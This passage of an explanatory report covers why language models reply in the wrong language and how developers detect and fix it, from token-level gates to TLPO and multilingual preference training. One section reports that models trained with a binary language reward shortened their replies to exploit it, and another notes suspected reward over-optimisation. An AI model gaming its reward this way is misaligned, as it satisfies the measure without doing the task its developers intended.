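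Random sampling explains only some of these errors, because the wrong-language token is often the model's top choice. Zhang and colleagues found that when such a token was among the candidates in the small model Qwen3-8B, it ranked first 56.74% of the time. Always picking the likeliest token therefore barely helped, lowering the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese from 4.5% to 4.2%. This rule avoids a wrong token that ranks lower, but it turns a 60% chance of a wrong token into a certainty.

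A token in the right language was among the three most likely 99.29% of the time. So at almost all these points, the model could still have continued in the right language, and a modest change in probabilities would have been enough to make it do so.

Part of the bias may come from how the model calculates its scores. The score for a token is

$$\text{score}_i = \|h\| \, \|e_i\| \cos(h, e_i)$$

where $h$ is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the text so far, and $e_i$ is the vector for token $i$. The cosine measures how well the two vectors match in direction. When $h$ and $e_i$ point in broadly the same direction, a longer $e_i$ raises the score even if the match is no better.

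Zhang and colleagues found that tokens from widely used languages tend to have longer vectors. In Qwen3-8B, the longest 5% of vectors included 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens but only 0.14% of tokens outside the Chinese, Japanese and Latin scripts. If length were unrelated to language, both figures would be 5%. When the researchers divided out the length at one confusion point, the wrong tokens disappeared from the top ten. But this bias can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have many long vectors.

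### How does the Language Confusion Gate work?

Since a right-language token is nearly always available, software can block the wrong ones without retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues built a small network, called the gate, that reads the vector $h$ before each token and predicts which of four kinds of token could reasonably come next: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or everything else. The software then removes any candidates of the kinds the gate rules out before drawing the next token.

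The gate was trained on the model's own predictions, corrected for bias from vector length, using about 78,000 samples in more than 200 languages. Several rules keep it from interfering too much, such as always allowing the script of the previous word and never blocking symbols or the "everything else" group.

The gate cut the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Chinese or Japanese from 4.5% to 0.1%, and the share with stray Latin letters from 12.1% to 2.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share with stray Latin letters fell from 8.4% to 2.9%. Translation quality stayed about the same. When Qwen3-8B reasoned through programming problems, the gate cut the share of replies with stray Chinese from 1.5% to 0.06%, while the share of correct programs fell from 67.9% to 67.2%.

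The gate also blocks some legitimate foreign words. In one set of sentences, 38.4% of the reference translations contain Latin letters. Qwen3-8B used Latin letters in 46.3% of its translations of the full set without the gate and 25.9% with it.

The gate would not help with Croatian. Croatian and English both use the Latin alphabet, so the gate can't distinguish a Croatian reply from an English one, or from Serbian in Latin letters. It also would not stop a Cyrillic word in a Croatian sentence, because it never blocks Cyrillic.

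### Where in the network does the switch arise?

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) gave Llama 3 8B prompts in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese, and used a tool that shows which tokens each layer would predict if it were the last.

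Even when the model answered in the right language, English tokens dominated the early and middle layers, and the right language overtook English only in the last few. When the model wrongly answered in English, this late change did not happen. A model may therefore answer a Turkish question in English because it started with English and never changed to Turkish.

Nie and colleagues tested how much depends on a single token by replacing the token at each confusion point with the one that a multilingual version of the same model produced. This raised the average LPR from 36.5% to 68.9%. The multilingual version reached 96.8%, so changing one token fixed many cases but not all.

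They also switched off the 100 neurons (small units within a layer) whose influence on the errors had dropped most after multilingual fine-tuning. This raised the share of lines in the right language from 36% to 78%, with little effect on two tests of language understanding. Switching off the 100 neurons that most often appeared among the influential ones had no effect. The multilingual version got about 98% of lines right, and the edited model got only 40% right in Korean, so the figures don't support Nie and colleagues' claim that their method matches multilingual fine-tuning for most languages.

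### Which training data leads to the wrong language?

English-heavy pretraining seems to make English a model's default language, while fine-tuning affects how often the model switches to it. The English in the middle layers is consistent with pretraining's role. Fine-tuning matters too, because Llama 2 and Llama 3 mostly stayed in the user's language after pretraining and stopped doing so only later.

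Fine-tuning is most harmful when the example replies are in a different language from their prompts. *CC-TUNING* (Ye, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared several sets of fine-tuning examples, including one made with SDRRL, a method meant to transfer a model's skills from English to other languages. Many of the SDRRL examples pair a prompt in one language with a reply in another. The table shows how often the models trained on each set summarised news articles in the language of the prompt.

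| Fine-tuning examples | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 95.5% |
| Multilingual | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| Multilingual, plus an English copy of each | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| SDRRL | 35.2% | 58.2% |

Adding an English copy of every example didn't harm the language of the summaries, even though it made more than half the data English. The pairing of prompt and reply seems to matter more than the amount of English. SDRRL also includes partly translated text and sentences that mix languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mismatched pairs. Still, the models learned only from examples, without any ratings. A developer trying to improve a chatbot's Croatian could accidentally cause the same damage.

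A chatbot can also mix closely related languages such as Croatian and Serbian. "Kupio sam" ("I bought") is the same in both, but the usual word for bread is "kruh" in Croatian and "hleb" in Serbian. If nothing earlier in the conversation points to one language, the model chooses between them based only on how often each word followed in its training text. Once it has written "hleb", more Serbian words become likely. Even without any reward, this could produce mixed Slavic sentences like those Ciklopea collected.

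Nobody appears to have measured how often models confuse these two languages. The line check would measure this poorly because the two overlap so much. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) applies another measure, language confusion entropy, to the benchmark's prompts, but those cover only the same 15 languages. A useful test would need prompts that make the model choose between words like "kruh" and "hleb".

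### What went wrong in ChatGPT in February 2024?

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began producing nonsense. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) reports invented words and incomplete sentences, and some replies mixed Spanish with English. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI posted its first notice at 6:40 p.m. Eastern Time and declared the problem solved at 11:14 the next morning.

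The bug that OpenAI blamed came with an update meant to improve the user experience, and it affected the step that picks words. A language model handles words as numbers, and on certain configurations of graphics processors, the programs that run its calculations gave incorrect results. The model "chose slightly wrong numbers", which became the wrong words. Because the model predicts each word from the text before it, including any wrong words, the errors could build on one another.

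The fix took less than a day, and OpenAI didn't mention retraining in its explanation. The replies were also incoherent, whereas a model that had learned to avoid a language would probably write fluently in another.

### Can prompts and settings change the language?

Text that the user never sees can lead a chatbot to answer in the wrong language. Marchisio and colleagues placed one sample exchange in another language before each monolingual prompt. Command R then answered only 5.5% of the English prompts entirely in English, compared with 99.5% without the sample. The same could happen when a system prompt contains examples in the wrong language, or when a memory feature adds old conversations in another language to the prompt.

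The position of an instruction matters too. Command R followed a separate instruction such as "Reply in Turkish" about 85% of the time, but only 69% of the time when the language was part of the request, as in "Write an essay in Korean".

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. In five repeated tests of Command R+, a version compressed to four bits per number had an average cross-lingual LPR of 90.1%, compared with 91.0% for the more precise version. The difference was small but larger than the variation between runs.

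System prompts and speech recognition have both been involved in reported cases, including the Welsh replies. A location setting could plausibly change a chatbot's language too, but there seem to be no documented cases of location or memory doing so.

### How can a developer tell these causes from a reward?

The table shows what each cause would typically look like.

| Cause | Model saved before reward training | Always picking the likeliest token | Onset |
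|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty learned from ratings | Keeps the right language | Can hide or exaggerate the switch | New model version |
| Fine-tuning examples | Already switches | Can hide or exaggerate the switch | New model version |
| Unlucky draws | Already switches now and then | Mostly stops the switch | None, unless the temperature changes |
| Prompt or memory | Switches if given the same text | Switch often remains | Change to the prompt or memory |
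| Fault in the running software | Works normally on a sound system | Depends on the fault | Sudden, without a new model |

The most informative test is to compare versions of the model saved before and after reward training, using the same prompts and settings. If the earlier version answers Croatian prompts in Croatian and the later one answers them in English, reward training is responsible. Harsh raters still might not be the reason, because preference tuning made stray words more common in Command R without any known difference between raters. Only the company can run this test on a closed model.

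Changing the temperature does not reliably show whether the reward caused the drift. In the worked example, an even split of the penalty at a beta of 0.2 raised the share of English replies to 24%. If the model had only one Croatian and one English way to begin, that share would fall to 9% at a temperature of 0.5 and to nothing at zero, even though the reward had caused the shift. If the reward had raised the share to 91% instead, every reply at zero would be in English. A developer should therefore also compare the probabilities of the opening tokens before and after reward training.

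If a chatbot starts answering in the wrong language on the day of an update, the update is probably the cause, but the timing doesn't show which part of it is responsible. Users see only the versions that a company releases, so even a gradual change during training reaches them all at once. The same release may also include new fine-tuning examples and a new system prompt. If an older version with unchanged parameters starts switching languages on the same day, the cause must be something other than training.

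## What prevents or reverses such a shift?

Developers can counter a shift in language use at every stage from collecting ratings to releasing the finished model. Correcting the ratings would most directly address the cause suggested in the Croatian story, but no published experiment seems to show that this keeps a chatbot answering in its users' language. The evidence for changes at later stages is better, though most of it comes from small open models.

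### Can developers correct for strict raters?

If each person compares two replies, their strictness applies to both and cancels out. OpenAI already collects some side-by-side comparisons when it tests new versions on users. But users have to read two replies instead of one, and comparing languages would mean showing some users replies they may not be able to read.

Adjusting existing votes takes fewer resources. A developer could subtract each region's average score before training the reward model. In the worked example, this would remove the whole gap of 1.386 between English and Croatian, even if the gap arose because the Croatian replies were bad and not because Croatian speakers were strict.

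Some quality gaps between languages are real. In an earlier edition of Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support*, Claude models' scores on a knowledge test in Yoruba were 52.7% to 80.3% of their English scores. If Yoruba speakers pressed thumbs-down because answers were wrong, the adjustment would make Yoruba's ratings match English's and hide the fault. A developer could train on the adjusted votes but monitor quality with the original ones. The adjustment is less likely to hide a real fault for British and American English, because replies in the two are probably about equally good and a gap in the votes is more likely to come from the raters.

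Adjusting by user is more precise than adjusting by region, because a region has both strict and generous raters. It also preserves some information about quality. If a bilingual person gives a thumbs-up to 70% of English replies and 40% of Croatian ones, subtracting that person's average from both leaves the 30-point difference. But most people vote rarely. An average of five votes has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so the developer would have to combine it with the average of similar users.

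A developer could also give the reward model information about who is voting, so that it can learn how groups differ. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) offers some evidence that groups' preferences can be learned separately. The researchers grouped the PRISM conversations by users' location and age and examined a language model's internal activity as it processed the replies. In that activity, preferred and rejected replies were about as easy to tell apart as in ordinary preference datasets. The researchers take this as support for the hypothesis that a model aligned with one set of preferences judges another poorly. But the result concerns which replies people prefer, not how strictly they vote. Training a reward model this way also requires the developer to keep personal information about raters.

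The most cautious option is to keep thumbs votes out of training and use them only to find faults. A developer can then compare Croatian users' votes before and after an update, so that if these users are consistently strict, their strictness doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose English replies to Croatian prompts rise from 1% to 24%, as in one version of the worked example, and Croatian speakers approve of 50% of Croatian replies but only 20% of English ones. Their overall approval would fall from 49.7% to 42.8%. With 1,000 votes before the update and 1,000 after it, a drop that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Someone who reads Croatian would still have to look at the replies to find out what went wrong, and the developer would give up a cheap source of training data.

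### Does preference data in more languages help?

In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested how the number of languages in preference training affects the quality of replies. They started with Aya 23 8B, a model that had learned from example replies in 23 languages but had no preference training. They translated about 50,000 English prompts into the other 22 languages and collected two replies to each prompt. One model replied in English, and a program translated its reply. A more multilingual model replied directly in the language of the prompt.

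A reward model chose the better reply over the translated one 91% of the time. Training on these choices should steer a chatbot away from the awkward wording of translations, such as ChatGPT's offer to "catch" Chinese users "steadily". The choices don't rely on users' votes, so a country's voting habits don't affect them directly, but any bias in the reward model does.

Dang and colleagues compared Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on a fixed set of comparisons, with RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), in which the model writes new replies during training and the reward model scores them. GPT-4 Turbo judged each trained model's replies against the original model's. The table shows the trained model's win rate minus its loss rate, in percentage points, averaged over all 23 languages.

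| Training data | DPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| English only, 50,000 prompts | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| 5 languages, 50,000 prompts | 4.7 | 18.6 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 9.9 | 16.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 11.2 | 16.4 |

Training on English preference data alone improved replies in other languages, and adding Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese improved them much more. After RLOO training in these five languages, the model won 54.9% of comparisons in the 18 others and lost 35.5%. A small language may therefore benefit without any preference data of its own. But the model had already been trained on example replies in all 23 languages, which probably protected it against drift, as multilingual examples did in the tests of Command R.

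More data did not always help. In the largest RLOO run, performance got much worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suggest that training may have over-optimised the reward model, and that using more languages and prompts may create more chances to exploit its weaknesses. When the data covered 23 languages instead of one, with the number of prompts fixed at 50,000, the model's lead in English fell from 18.5 points to 8.0 with DPO but rose from 9.0 to 16.0 with RLOO.

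The study did not distinguish dialects, so it provides no evidence about British English or African American English. Both replies to each prompt were in the prompt's language, so the data, like the Croatian example, includes no English replies to prompts in other languages.

*Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called CRPO. For each prompt, it uses a good and a bad reply in the user's language and a good and a bad reply in English. It trains the model to rank the good reply in the user's language first, then the good English reply, then the bad reply in the user's language, and the bad English reply last.

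Researchers translated 3,000 examples into five languages and trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often GPT-5, which was told to penalise replies in the wrong language, preferred the trained Llama 3 8B to a version that had learned only from example replies. CLO, an earlier method, treats a reply in the user's language as better than one in English.

| Language | DPO | CLO | CRPO |
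|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.4% | 58.1% | 62.4% |
| Indonesian | 60.4% | 53.0% | 68.4% |
| Korean | 66.0% | 53.4% | 68.8% |
| Swahili | 47.0% | 44.9% | 62.2% |
| Bengali | 36.9% | 33.3% | 55.7% |

Training that simply penalised English (CLO) did worst in every language and could also damage other skills. On an Indonesian reading test, Llama 3 scored 35.1% after CLO, compared with 64.2% after DPO and 65.9% after CRPO. Lee and colleagues conclude that a model needs to learn about quality as well as language.

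CRPO doesn't fully solve the problem for languages a model barely knows. The older Llama 2 got worse in Swahili and Bengali with all three methods, and won only 36.8% of Bengali comparisons after CRPO. Training also takes more computing power, since each step processes four replies. The win rates combine language and quality, so they don't show how often the model replied in the right language.

CRPO's ranking is also debatable, because the right order depends on the reader. It puts a good English reply above a bad reply in the user's language, which suits a bilingual programmer but not someone who reads only Swahili.

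For languages with very little data, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) propose preparing a model to learn quickly in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*. The method repeatedly takes a small practice step on preference data from one language, tests the adjusted model on new data from that language, and changes the model's starting point so that later practice steps help more. The model can then adapt to a new language with as few as 100 comparisons, though one unusual rater could supply much of such a small dataset. The largest reported win-rate improvement over ordinary training is 33.4%.

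*CAPO* (2025) treats preferences differently depending on how much better the preferred reply is. With this method, models' accuracy in ranking preferred replies above rejected ones rose by 16–33%. This study and the meta-learning study both measured how well models learn preferences, so neither shows that a model stays in the user's language.

### What happens when a developer rewards the right language?

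The obvious repair is to reward replies in the right language and penalise the others. *TLPO* tested this with GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning models. A reply with no words in a wrong language earned +1 and any other reply earned −1. The four models tested were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, Ministral 8B and Gemma 3 4B.

Replies became shorter in three of the four models. Llama's and Ministral's shrank sharply as soon as training began, and Gemma's fell to about three-quarters of their original length, while the length of Qwen's stayed stable. The researchers think the models were exploiting the reward, since a shorter reply has fewer chances to contain a wrong word.

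Suppose each word has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the wrong language. A 300-word reply has a 74% chance of containing no errors and earns an average reward of 0.48, while a 50-word reply has a 95% chance and earns 0.90. The reward was meant to correct the model's language, but the model can nearly double it by writing shorter replies, without getting any better at staying in the right language.

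A reward for the share of words in the right language, such as DeepSeek's, would avoid this problem. In the example, the expected share is 99.9% whether the reply is short or long. A separate reward for helpfulness might also discourage replies that are too short.

TLPO (Token-Level Policy Optimization) avoids the problem by training only on the place where a reply goes wrong. The model writes a reply, and a program finds the first token in a wrong language. If there is none, the reply plays no part in training. Otherwise, the program takes the 16 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point and has the model continue each one by three tokens to see whether it leads to a wrong language. It then assigns each candidate $t_i$ an advantage:

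$$A_i = \frac{\pi(t_i)\,\big(R(t_i) - \mu\big)}{Z}$$

$\pi(t_i)$ is the token's probability, $R(t_i)$ its reward, and $\mu$ the average reward weighted by probability. $Z$ makes the absolute values of the advantages add up to 1.

Suppose the only three candidate tokens are a wrong one with a probability of 50% and two right ones with 30% and 10%. Their advantages are −0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. Training therefore makes the wrong token less likely and raises the probabilities of the right ones in proportion to their original values, so the model's preference between them should change little. Shortening the reply brings no advantage, because the candidates are alternatives for the same position.

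The researchers trained each model separately for Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. They compared TLPO with supervised fine-tuning on example replies and with DPO and ORPO, which learn from pairs of whole replies. In each pair, only the preferred reply was free of wrong-language words. The table gives averages over all models and languages. A clean reply has no wrong-language words, and accuracy is the average over ten tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions.

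| Method | Clean replies, English allowed | Accuracy | Clean replies, English counted as wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 96.68% | 58.35% | 63.27% | 58.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 99.14% | 50.71% | 47.20% | 50.71% |
| DPO | 98.31% | 55.94% | 72.73% | 54.60% |
| ORPO | 97.27% | 55.12% | 69.75% | 54.61% |
| TLPO | 99.19% | 58.08% | 77.59% | 56.17% |

When English was allowed, TLPO was barely better than fine-tuning at removing words in the wrong language, but it lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points, compared with 7.64 for fine-tuning. Banning English was harder and reduced accuracy more with every method except fine-tuning, whose accuracy was already low. The researchers suggest that suppressing English interferes with the model's English-language knowledge. A complete ban may also be undesirable, since many languages use English abbreviations and technical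 terms.

Some individual results were worse than the averages. After TLPO training in Arabic, with English allowed, Llama's average accuracy fell from 56.10% to 53.53%, while DPO left it at 55.77%. When Llama had to solve problems stated in English by working in Arabic, its accuracy fell from 74.86% to 65.18%. Using more candidates reduced the loss in a test with Llama in Korean, where accuracy dropped by 4.4 points with four candidates but by less than one point with 16.

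Training took 6 to 10 hours for each model and language on eight high-end graphics processors. That is practical for one language, but the experiments don't show whether a single model can learn dozens of languages this way without the fixes interfering with each other.

TLPO would need a different detector for Croatian. Its current detector recognises languages by their script, so like the Language Confusion Gate, it can't tell Croatian from English, because both use the Latin alphabet. It worked well for the languages tested, and a manual check found only nine mistakes among the 10,937 cases it flagged. A detector that looks at whole words or sentences could tell Croatian from English, but it would make more mistakes, and the model could learn to exploit them during training.

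### Why do average scores miss a small language?

Suppose 0.5% of a chatbot's rated conversations are in Croatian and users in every language approve of 80% of replies. A new version then fails so badly in Croatian that approval there drops to zero. Overall approval falls only from 80% to 79.6%:

$$0.995 \times 80\% + 0.005 \times 0\% = 79.6\%$$

In an A/B test with 10,000 votes on each version, the difference in approval has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a fall of 0.4 points would look like chance. To detect it reliably, the company would need roughly 157,000 votes on each version. If the new version also raised approval by half a point in every other language, overall approval would rise to 80.1%, and the update would look like an improvement.

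Splitting the same votes by language would reveal the failure immediately. About 50 of the 10,000 votes would be on Croatian conversations, with none of the expected 40 thumbs-up. But 50 votes are too few to detect a partial shift, such as the fall from 49.7% to 42.8% in the earlier example.

A direct test is more sensitive and needs no users. A developer can give the new version 300 Croatian prompts and have a program check the language of the replies. If 1% of replies were in English, the chance of seeing none would be 5%, so finding none makes a rate above 1% unlikely. Testing 100 languages this way takes 30,000 replies, which cost little compared with training a model.

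The prompts should include difficult mathematics as well as small talk, because some reasoning models switched out of the user's language only on harder problems. The developer should also use the same system prompts and temperature as the released product. Testing language varieties takes more work, since speakers have to write prompts that bring out telltale words such as "flat" or "kruh".

### What can word counts, testers and a rollback add?

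Tests that check which language a chatbot replies in don't catch verbal tics. To find these, a developer can compare how often each word appears in replies from the old and new versions. OpenAI relied on someone noticing "goblin" first, but a program could rank all words by how much their use had changed, and people could review the top of the list. If the program flagged every change that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, a vocabulary of 50,000 words would produce about 500 false alarms, so it should also take the size of each change into account.

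Developers would need to do this separately for each language, because a Chinese phrase would hardly show up in a count dominated by English. They would need to count phrases as well as words, because the individual words in "I will catch you steadily" are ordinary. OpenAI says its goblin investigation led to new tools for auditing model behaviour, but doesn't say whether they work across languages.

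Human testers can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as some of OpenAI's did before the April 2025 update. The company has since promised to block a launch if testers' impressions are bad enough, even when the A/B results look good. Testers can only catch language drift if they speak the language, however. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some new versions before release, which could bring in speakers of languages that its staff don't speak.

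If a shift gets past these checks, the fastest repair is to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This also undoes the update's improvements. A rollback doesn't remove the faulty version's replies from the examples collected for the next model, so the developer has to filter those out separately.

### Have developers promised to test each language?

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to explain known limitations when it announced updates. It did not mention the language of replies. A switch out of Croatian could count as a reliability failure, but only if someone tested for it.

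A more specific promise followed in February 2026, when India's IT minister announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments (IANS, *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, 2026). The signatories include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. They agreed to improve how they evaluate AI systems in different languages and cultures. In *The Big Picture*, The Asia Group expects them to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, an international scheme in which AI companies describe their practices.

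In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) welcome these voluntary commitments but warn that they could become a box-checking exercise. They point out that some languages with millions of speakers appear in only one test, and that tests translated from English can miss what local users ask about. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to allow independent researchers to run their own tests.

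Anthropic already publishes some results by language. The current edition of its *Multilingual support* lists scores for four Claude models on Global-MMLU, a knowledge test in 42 languages, as percentages of each model's English score. The company is also working with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project on tests of farming and legal tasks in Indian languages, and it intends to make these tests public.

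Such scores can show that a model answers fewer questions correctly in Yoruba than in English, but not that it has stopped replying in Yoruba. Global-MMLU extends a multiple-choice test, so a model can pick the right option without writing a sentence in the language. To rule out a case like the Croatian one, a developer could also publish the share of ordinary prompts that each version of the model answers in the language of the prompt, broken down by language.
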